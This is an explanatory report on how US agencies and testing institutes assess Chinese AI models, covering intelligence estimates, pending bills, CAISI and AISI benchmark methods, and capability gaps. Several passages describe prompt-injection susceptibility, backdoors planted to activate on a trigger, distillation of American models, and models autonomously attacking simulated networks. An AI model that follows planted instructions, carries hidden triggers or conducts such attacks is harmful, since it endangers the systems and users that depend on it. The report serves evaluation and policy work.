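# US intelligence assessments of Chinese AI systems, and what a National Intelligence Estimate on them could cover

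## What a National Intelligence Estimate is and who assesses Chinese AI

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the most formal judgement that the US intelligence agencies write together on a question of national security. The intelligence community is made up of 18 agencies and offices, including the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to head the community, after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024).

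US officials have published threat assessments, security warnings, laboratory tests and committee reports on Chinese AI since January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released R1, a model that won Chinese systems a worldwide following. There is no publicly known NIE on the subject. A secret one could exist, since the agencies normally classify their estimates and release at most a summary. But the sponsors of the *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill that would order one, wrote that an estimate "is needed".

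### What an estimate is

National Intelligence Estimates are "considered judgments as to the likely course of events", according to a participant in the process quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011). The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is responsible for producing them. Its drafters can use everything the intelligence agencies hold, including reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite pictures, and foreign newspapers and websites. The finished text goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. An agency that disagrees may have its view recorded, but the conclusions are still the Director's official position. According to *National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, an official summary of the council's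 publications, the NIC also writes special estimates at short notice, usually on a narrower question, and a range of less formal reports.

Most requests come from inside the executive branch. An old CIA description of the process lists the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council as the usual outside customers. According to the same description, the largest number of estimates began with the national intelligence officers, who each cover a region or subject and propose an estimate when they see trouble that policymakers have missed.

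Congress requests estimates less often, and not always successfully. In 2002 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on Iraq's weapons and received it four weeks later. A defense law for 2007 required one on Iran. The House then tried to mandate one on climate change by law. The Bush administration objected that this set "a harmful precedent", and House and Senate negotiators dropped the requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

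This formal process does not guarantee that an estimate is right. The Iraq estimate is the standard example. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's major key judgements (the main conclusions at the front) "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the Iraq work that year also concluded that, with few exceptions, NIEs "have not carried great weight in policy deliberations", and that drafters mostly compiled what the same analysts had already written elsewhere. An NIE does show who supports a judgement and whether any agency refused to support it.

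By tradition, an NIE covers foreign developments and leaves out any direct comparison with American strength. That is awkward for AI, because published measurements of Chinese models mostly show the gap between them and American ones. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from late 1990, when intelligence assessments (none of them an NIE) predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cost many lives. Several senators voted against the war largely on that basis, and the ground fighting was over in days. A former committee staffer blamed the fact that nobody had told the senators about American capabilities such as stealth aircraft. An estimate that described DeepSeek's models without comparing them to American ones could mislead in the same way.

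The other custom is secrecy, which helps with only some of the questions about Chinese AI. The Congressional Research Service judged NIEs most valuable where the intelligence collection is sensitive or outsiders know little, and doubted that they were better than good academic work on broad topics. Anyone can download and test many of the Chinese models, so the agencies have little advantage in assessing those. But a single intercepted message might reveal what officials in Beijing privately ask of the companies, which testing can't.

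### The other documents a reader will meet

The following documents differ in who writes them, what evidence the writers can use and what standing the result has, though people often quote them interchangeably.

| Document | Who writes it | Secret sources? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate | The NIC, with the intelligence agencies | Yes, of every kind | Official position of the DNI |
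| Annual Threat Assessment | The NIC, with the intelligence agencies | Available to the writers; the public text is unclassified | The community's official evaluation of threats, which Congress requires by law |
| Joint security advisory | The agencies that sign it | Possibly; readers usually cannot tell | Warning and advice, which companies may ignore |
| CAISI evaluation | Commerce Department specialists | None described; they test the models | Technical finding, with no power to ban anything |
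| Congressional committee report | Members and their staff | Mostly open material, though members can see some secrets | Recommendations |
| Think-tank study | Researchers outside government | Normally none | Whatever its evidence and reasoning earn |

Agencies issue joint advisories to prompt action. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, issued one on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American systems. It advises US developers to detect and block such use, change how models respond to it, and share intelligence with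 one another, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

In the advisory, the agencies wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They judged it likely that officials knew what the firms were doing, which is a much weaker claim than saying officials ordered it. The public summary gives no source for this judgement, so readers have to take the agencies' word for it.

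The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is not an intelligence agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to test leading Chinese models and publish the results. It is also responsible for assessing how widely people adopt foreign AI and whether the systems carry security weaknesses or foreign influence. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), CAISI staff tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, so outsiders can repeat those tests, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

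Tests of this kind can establish what a model does but not why its makers built it that way, and officials sometimes claim more than the results support. CAISI's specialists found that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. In the same announcement, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is policy advocacy that the benchmarks do not prove.

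Congressional committees advocate policies more openly in their reports. In April 2025, the House select committee on China reported on DeepSeek and recommended wider export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025). Such recommendations take effect only if Congress passes a law or an agency decides to act on them.

Think-tank studies have no official standing, but readers can usually check their sources. For a paper on how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adopting AI, RAND (2026) gathered more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated academic journals, and added officers' public statements and press reports. But such articles show only what Chinese officers and scholars are willing to publish, which may be quite different from what the PLA has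 in service.

Some intelligence on Chinese AI reaches its users without a public document. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) cites a December 2026 Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American AI laboratories on where Chinese work is advancing or struggling. Congress knows about the unit. The published record is therefore a poor guide to how much the agencies know or whom they tell.

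### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The closest thing to a public intelligence judgement on Chinese AI is about a page in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Congress requires the assessment by law. It covers threats from drug trafficking to nuclear weapons, mainly over the coming year, and the NIC coordinates the text with every part of the intelligence community, much as it would for an NIE. The main difference is breadth, since the annual assessment gives each subject a few paragraphs while an NIE examines one question in depth.

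The agencies said that China is the United States' most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace it as the global AI leader by 2030. They said China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, using a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They also said that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American economic competitiveness and national security advantages, and that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars. Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, repeated the claim about 2030 in her written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March (Gabbard, 2026).

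These judgements are thin, because the AI passage contains no supporting evidence and no confidence level, which is a rating of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. The 2030 date did not require secret collection either, since China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. "Leader" is also ambiguous, because a country could be ahead in some areas of AI and behind in others. In testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly pursuing efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, even though DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk of building artificial general intelligence.

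In their AI passage, the agencies named no Chinese company or model and gave no figure for how far Chinese systems trail American ones. They also did not discuss what happens to the data of Americans who use Chinese apps, whether the models are easy to attack, or whether they repeat official Chinese positions.

The 2026 text also left out influence operations. A year earlier, the same agencies had written that the PLA likely planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate personas, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* (2025). In 2024 they had warned that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress critics abroad. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of disinformation or election interference in the 2026 text or at the hearing, and noted this alongside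 the administration's wider retreat from work on misinformation. That retreat may explain the omission, or the drafters may have been trimming, since they cautioned in the foreword against treating every problem in the world as a direct threat to the United States. Because the text shows what officials chose to publish, the omission is weak evidence that analysts changed their minds about China.

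News reports can also introduce errors when they retell an assessment. Gabbard described an August 2025 extortion campaign in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and emergency services, and her written statement named no country. Defense One called the campaign "China-run". It may have had other grounds for saying so, but someone who read only the news story would think the attribution to China came from the DNI's statement.

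### The developers, and three ways their models reach American users

Four Chinese developers appear repeatedly in this material. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous with its R1 model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The distillation advisory named all four and two smaller firms, MiniMax and StepFun.

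An American can end up using a Chinese model in three ways, which differ in who receives what the user types and who controls the model afterwards.

The simplest is the developer's own hosted service. A person uses the DeepSeek app, or a program sends a request to DeepSeek's programming interface, and the questions and any uploaded files go to computers that DeepSeek controls, where the model runs. The company can change the model overnight or close the account. This group includes American-branded products that forward customers' questions to that interface without telling them.

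The alternatives exist because most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the trained numerical values that determine how a model responds. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes the labs as going "all in" on openness and charging far less than their foreign competitors. Once the weights are public, an American cloud company can load them onto its own machines and sell access, which is called third-party hosting. The user's text goes to the host, and the Chinese developer sees none of it unless the host passes it on. The model still has any political slant or vulnerability to attack it had when the developer released it.

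A company can also download the weights and run the model itself, on computers it owns or rents. Its data can then stay on those computers, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. The company may also train the model on its own material, which produces a derivative model, and sell the result inside a product under a new name. According to Luong, there were more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A customer who buys a product built on one of them may never learn that it uses Qwen. Without testing, it is also unclear which of the original model's behaviors the extra training removed.

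A warning about "DeepSeek" can be sound for one of these users and irrelevant to another. A hospital that runs R1-0528, a 2025 version of R1, on its own server is unaffected by where DeepSeek stores chats from its app. But it should care a great deal about NIST's report that agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read.

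## Setting the questions and matching them to evidence

Drafters of an estimate normally begin with terms of reference, a short paper that sets out the questions they will answer. Two members of Congress have already written a version of those questions for Chinese AI in H.R. 6909, the China AI Threat Assessment Act. The White House and several congressional committees have put overlapping questions to the Commerce and State Departments. An analyst can answer some of these questions with only a downloaded model and computers to run it on. Others depend on what a few officials in Beijing intend, and a few are worded too loosely for any evidence to settle.

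### What H.R. 6909 would require

Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 December 2025. It would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days from enactment to send Congress an estimate on AI systems that entities in China develop or deploy. The Director would have to coordinate with the relevant intelligence agencies. The sponsors named two of these, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces.

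The bill went to the Intelligence Committee, and the House has recorded no action on it since. If it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Vindman and Pfluger would have to introduce it again.

The sponsors want five things in the estimate. On bias, the agencies would evaluate whether, and how much, Chinese commercial AI systems discriminate by ethnicity, religion, political views or nationality. This is the most testable part of the bill. A tester can give a model two job applications that differ only in the name, one Han Chinese and one Uyghur, and compare its answers over many trials. But the sponsors did not ask for the same test on American models, and without it a reader cannot tell whether a bias is unique to Chinese models. Models also pick up prejudice from their training text, so a biased answer does not show that anyone introduced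 the bias on purpose.

The agencies would also analyze training data, architecture (how a model's internal parts fit together) and intended uses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its architecture from the files. Training data is much harder to analyze, because developers rarely publish it and nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the weights. The term "intended uses" fits a general-purpose chatbot poorly, because people use one for many purposes, including homework and writing malware. Marketing materials show only the uses the developer hopes customers will pay for.

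The sponsors next list the potential use of these systems for influence operations, surveillance or information manipulation against the United States and its allies, and the risks that their global spread poses to democratic norms, civil liberties and military decision-making. They did not specify whose military decision-making they meant. The phrase might refer to an American officer who relies on software with a Chinese model inside it, or to a Chinese commander who acts on bad advice from an AI system in a crisis. Different analysts would work on these two problems.

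Finally, the agencies would recommend how they and US allies should monitor, assess and counter malign uses of Chinese AI.

### Problems in the drafting

The bill's definition of AI includes "any system, algorithm, software, or model" that performs tasks requiring human-like cognition, such as prediction and the control of physical or digital systems. Read literally, this covers a hobby drone's autopilot, a phone's face unlock and a shopping site's recommendations. By contrast, the think-tank study *Red Lines* (2026) deals with advanced general-purpose systems and counts at least seven Chinese developers of them, a list that a team could assess in six months.

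Drafters could narrow the scope themselves, but an estimate limited to DeepSeek, Qwen and their rivals would leave out the facial-recognition cameras that Chinese firms sell to foreign police forces, which probably matter more to civil liberties than any chatbot does. It is also unclear who "developed" a derivative model. If an American company retrains Qwen and sells it under a new name, the product could fall inside or outside the estimate depending on how drafters interpret "developed".

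The omissions are more serious. None of the five elements explicitly covers what Chinese companies do with their app users' data, whether the models are easy to attack, or how many American products have a Chinese model hidden inside, although "surveillance" could be read broadly enough to include data. The agencies could satisfy every element without telling a hospital that the model it runs is easy to hijack, which is among the better documented problems with Chinese models.

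The request for recommendations conflicts with the convention that estimates give judgements and leave the choice of policy to officials. One reason for the convention is that an analyst who has recommended a policy has a motive to read later evidence in its favor. Recommending how to monitor and assess Chinese AI does no harm, since that is the agencies' own work, but advice on how to "counter" it would involve policy options such as bans on government purchases, which members of Congress have been writing into intelligence and defense bills. The drafters would do best to estimate how Beijing and the companies would probably respond to each option, without recommending any of them.

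The text also contains nothing about secrecy. If the agencies classified the estimate as usual, the businesses and state governments that are deciding whether to use Qwent might never see it. The estimate would also be a single report with no update. The drafters would have six months, compared with the few weeks that the Iraq estimate took, but DeepSeek revised R1 about four months after releasing it. Some of the models they tested first would be out of date before they finished.

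### What the other mandates add

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers much of what H.R. 6909 leaves out, because it has CAISI look for security weaknesses as well as foreign influence. That work extends to critical infrastructure and the rest of the economy, according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It specifically includes looking for backdoors, which are behaviors someone has planted in a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. CAISI is also to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

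Two other items in the plan directly concern the intelligence agencies. One is to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and distribute it among several bodies, including CAISI. The other is for the Defense Department and ODNI to keep updating a joint assessment of how far the military and intelligence services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. Estimates traditionally avoid this kind of side-by-side comparison. All of these items are "recommended policy actions", with no deadlines or funding attached.

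Some money followed in the budget for fiscal 2026, though with vaguer instructions than press coverage suggests. In the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*, members recommended up to $10 million for CAISI to do six things:

- measure what leading Chinese models can do
- compare them with American models on benchmarks
- detect vulnerabilities in advanced models
- estimate the gap between Chinese and American progress
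- estimate "likely and plausible future Chinese AI capabilities"
- assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models

The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $6 million. Its *Senate Report 119-44* directed NIST to publish regular unclassified assessments of foreign models and to track what drives their performance, such as computing power and access to data.

The two chambers agreed on up to $10 million "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", as quoted in *FY26 Appropriations*, a summary of the deal by the budget newsletter FBIQ. Neither that passage nor the NIST section of the spending act (Congressional Record, 2026) mentions China. The act became law on 23 January. The instructions for NIST to evaluate Chinese models come from the House committee's report, though *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*, a South China Morning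 Post story in The Star, attributed them to the act. Agencies usually follow such reports because the same committees decide their next budget. But the deal sets only a maximum, so NIST could spend much less than $10 million.

Forecasting future Chinese capabilities is an odd task for CAISI. Such forecasts are traditionally the work of an intelligence estimate, but the House appropriators gave this one to specialists who test software. These specialists can extend the trend in their own test scores, but they cannot see smuggled chips or a finished model that a Chinese company has not released unless an intelligence agency tells them. The Action Plan's arrangement for sharing intelligence with CAISI therefore matters a good deal, and there is little public evidence of how well it works.

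The *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), or H.R. 6275, contains by far the most detailed set of questions. James Moylan, Guam's delegate, introduced the bill in the House on 21 November 2025, and Vindman is a cosponsor. It would require the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress within 180 days and then annually for three years. Its sponsors want to keep export controls up to date. The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill in *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), arguing that policymakers must otherwise decide on controls without adequate information.

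The contents reflect that purpose, as nine of the 16 required parts concern chips, the equipment and software used to make them, computing power or the controls themselves. H.R. 6909 mentions none of these. Commerce would also count China's humanoid robots, add up state funding for AI and describe how Chinese officials get developers to disclose information or hand over models. It would analyze what happens to the data that apps collect, including any use for surveillance.

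Some of the questions about models are well chosen. For each important open-weight model, Commerce would examine the published files and the security consequences of following the developer's installation instructions. This matters because some developers publish program code alongside the weights, and a user who follows the instructions runs that code on their own machine. Commerce would also have to answer some impossible questions, such as how many tokens each model processes worldwide. No one can count what private copies of an open-weight model produce.

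Commerce would also be evaluating its own work, because it administers the export controls on chips and the last of the 16 parts is an assessment of how effective those controls are. An intelligence agency has less at stake in that assessment.

The Senate text of the *China AI Power Report Act*, which Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026, partly deals with this. It would make the State Department a joint author and add the intelligence committees to the recipients. The report's authors would have to use existing intelligence products as far as practicable and brief Congress, with a classified portion, within 90 days of each report. In both the House and Senate versions, the report is unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and includes American figures for comparison where they apply. In June 2026, Moylan tried to attach the House version to a larger bill through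 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

House appropriators released another request that month, in their draft State Department budget for fiscal 2027. According to The Star, they want a report on China's progress toward AI that does research autonomously and improves itself "without human intervention", along with a comparison of Chinese and American approaches to AI safety. The House Science Committee approved a bill to establish a testing center at NIST by law, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. It would be called the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps CAISI's initials.

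H.R. 6909 is the only one of these mandates that includes questions about discrimination by ethnicity and religion, and about democratic norms. It is also the only one that would require the intelligence agencies to reach a joint judgement. If Congress passes any version of it, the drafters would benefit from taking most of their technical questions from the other mandates.

### Making a vague element answerable

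The element on influence, for example, needs much more precise wording. The sponsors ask for an assessment of the "potential use" of Chinese AI for influence operations, surveillance or information manipulation. Any capable language model can write propaganda, including every American one, so the answer to a question about potential is always yes. The sponsors also don't specify who would use the AI this way or by what date.

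Leaving surveillance aside, an analyst could replace the element with three questions:

1. When Americans ask the most widely used Chinese models about Taiwan, Xinjiang or US politics in English, how often do the answers repeat official Chinese positions, compared with the answers of American models?
2. Since January 2025, has the Chinese state used any of these models to produce material for a covert campaign aimed at Americans?
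3. How likely is it that, by 31 December 2028, Chinese officials will instruct a developer to change what its model tells users outside China about Taiwan or an American election?

A laboratory can answer the question about what the systems say today in a few weeks. The question about covert campaigns concerns past events, and the evidence would be accounts that social media companies have taken down, records from AI providers and intercepted communications. The question about official instructions requires a forecast and most needs an intelligence agency. Its two-year horizon includes Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028 and the American one that November, when officials would have the strongest motive to give such instructions.

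The forecast is useful only if the analysts write down in advance what would change their minds. Suppose the hosted version of a model starts describing a Taiwanese candidate as a separatist, while copies that people downloaded earlier answer as before. Nobody in China can alter those copies, so the comparison shows that the company changed its service. If three competing companies made the same change in the same week, an official instruction would become much more likely, and a leaked or intercepted order would confirm it. If both elections passed and no company's answers changed, analysts should lower their estimate for the next crisis.

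A cautious company might slant its model's answers without any instruction, because its managers guess what officials want. Testing the model cannot distinguish this from obedience to an order. An American user gets the same slanted answer either way, but the difference matters in judging whether Beijing regards these models as a tool to use against foreigners.

### Which evidence could answer which question

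What a Chinese model or company could do, what it has done, and why it did so are separate questions that usually require different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence most likely to answer it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How far are Chinese models behind American ones? | Model testing | How good the unreleased models are |
| What can Chinese companies and the state learn from users' data? | Network data; Chinese laws and company policies | Whether officials have asked for it |
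| Are the models easy to attack? | Model testing | How exposed a particular user's system is |
| Has someone planted hidden behavior? | Model testing; secret collection | Whether a model that passes is clean |
| Who depends on Chinese models? | Company records; download and traffic counts | Private copies and renamed derivatives |
| Do the models slant or censor their answers? | Model testing in several languages | Who wanted the slant |
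| Do China's armed forces use them? | Purchase notices and military journals; secret collection | Whether a purchase ever reached a unit |

Model testing is the strongest evidence on the list because rivals and skeptics can repeat it, but testers find only what they look for. If a model gives bad code to one user in a thousand, and only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, a tester who never types that phrase will pass the model.

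Network data comes from recording what an app sends and where. A researcher can do this with their own phone, and the result is hard to dispute. But it doesn't show what happens to the data after it reaches the company's server. Evidence about that would have to come from company insiders, Chinese law or espionage.

Company records would be the best evidence on dependence, since a software firm knows which model is inside its product. The intelligence agencies are badly placed to get these records because they work under strict legal limits on gathering information about Americans. The Commerce Department or a regulator could ask the firms for them, but H.R. 6909 does not require the Director to consult either. An estimate that followed the bill closely would therefore probably be weakest on users in the United States.

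Chinese documents are plentiful and cheap to collect. Purchase notices, technical standards and journal articles can show that a military unit wanted a particular model, sometimes with a date and a price. But the people who write them may have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning a contract or pleasing a superior.

That leaves official intentions, unreleased models and private dealings between companies and the state to secret collection. Even on these subjects, one intercepted boast from a mid-level official proves little. Secret collection is also slow. CAISI can download a new model on the day of its release, but recruiting a source inside a Chinese laboratory may take years. With 180 days to write, the agencies would have to answer the questions about intent mostly from what they had already collected.

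## Measuring how capable Chinese models are

CAISI has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests advanced AI, published its first comparison of open-weight models with the leading closed ones in July 2026. Both have found that the best Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones. In December 2026, AISI reported that a Chinese model anyone can download had matched a restricted American model from June at breaking into simulated company networks.

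### From a download to a single score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest description of the American method. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and loaded them onto servers it controls. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's hosted service, the company could not see the questions or change the model during testing. The drawback is that the hosted version may behave differently, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

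CAISI then checked its setup, because a badly configured model can score much lower than it otherwise would. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends and re-ran two tests for which the company had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics. The results matched Z.ai's. Skeptics have some reason to want this check, since CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary greeted its first DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai had written for the mathematics benchmarks, because GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on them without it.

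CAISI then runs both public and private benchmarks, because a model's training text may include the questions and answers of the public ones. In one private benchmark, PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones where a Chinese model did badly.

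Finally, the specialists combine all these results into one ability score per model. They borrow a technique called item response theory from the people who design school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. For the GLM-5.2 report, those results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

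CAISI publishes the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If a model solves 50% of tasks of a certain difficulty, its odds are 1. A model 200 points behind has odds lower by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16. Its odds are therefore about 0.316, which means it solves about 24% of the same tasks.

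The same 200 points make much less difference on easy tasks. If the stronger model solves 95% of them, the weaker one solves about 86%. Benchmarks on which every leading model scores near 100% are therefore a poor measure of the gap between them.

The testers convert a score gap into months by finding an earlier American model that scored about the same as the Chinese one and counting the time between their release dates. They also draw trend lines through the models that set a national record when they came out.

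The formula treats ability as a single quantity, which is only roughly true. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score, which understates its mathematical ability and overstates its hacking ability. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate score for cyber tasks.

### The results so far

In CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks, according to NIST. Those models are now long out of date.

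That December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than V3.1. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking exercises in a benchmark called Cybench, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But it scored 93% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5. In most later results too, Chinese models come close to American ones on exam questions and fall further behind on long practical jobs.

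By May 2026, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had left out. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, the scores were 46% and 79%.

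V4 Pro's ability score was 800. Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, scored 999, so the gap between them is almost exactly the 200 points used in the worked example. GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula gives V4 Pro a success rate of about 7%.

The July report on GLM-5.2 showed a smaller gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6.

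The individual benchmarks in that report show how much the choice of task matters. The strongest American model CAISI tested was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had offered only to selected security specialists.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford mathematics problems | Solve advanced high-school problems | 98% | 95% |
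| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91% | 93% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75% | 90% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 42% | 80% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 21% | 57% |

The length and difficulty of the tasks probably explain more of GLM-5.2's uneven results than leaked answers do. Memorizing leaked answers may partly explain why it did better on some public tests than on the private one, but it also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

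AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. CAISI had found the same with different tasks. That agreement is some of the best evidence on the subject, because a British institute has less reason than the Commerce Department to favor American companies. On a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into step by step, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months. In unpublished tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

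The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, for any of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it for 20 on average. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when partial progress was counted as well as full success, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

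The testers also gave Kimi K3 a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and its designers had built in a working attack route.

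Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its weights two weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it had held the weights back to test and strengthen its security controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could build complete working attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the gap on this skill was about four months.

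GLM-5.3 did less well in an independent test by the security firm Irregular. It completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The most recent result is from Britain's AISI, whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model that Moonshot released in October, with weights in November, to one that Anthropic released in June. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded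 once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither could break into the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already beaten. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" while openly available models have become more capable.

CAISI appears to have published nothing on Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early December, GLM-5.3 was the latest Chinese model in the center's news list at NIST. The center is named CAISSI in the newest entries.

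### Why the published gaps differ

The same model can be two months behind or eight, depending on who measures it and how.

| Chinese model | Who tested it, and on what | American model at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, on five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, on short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
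| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, on four subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, on cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
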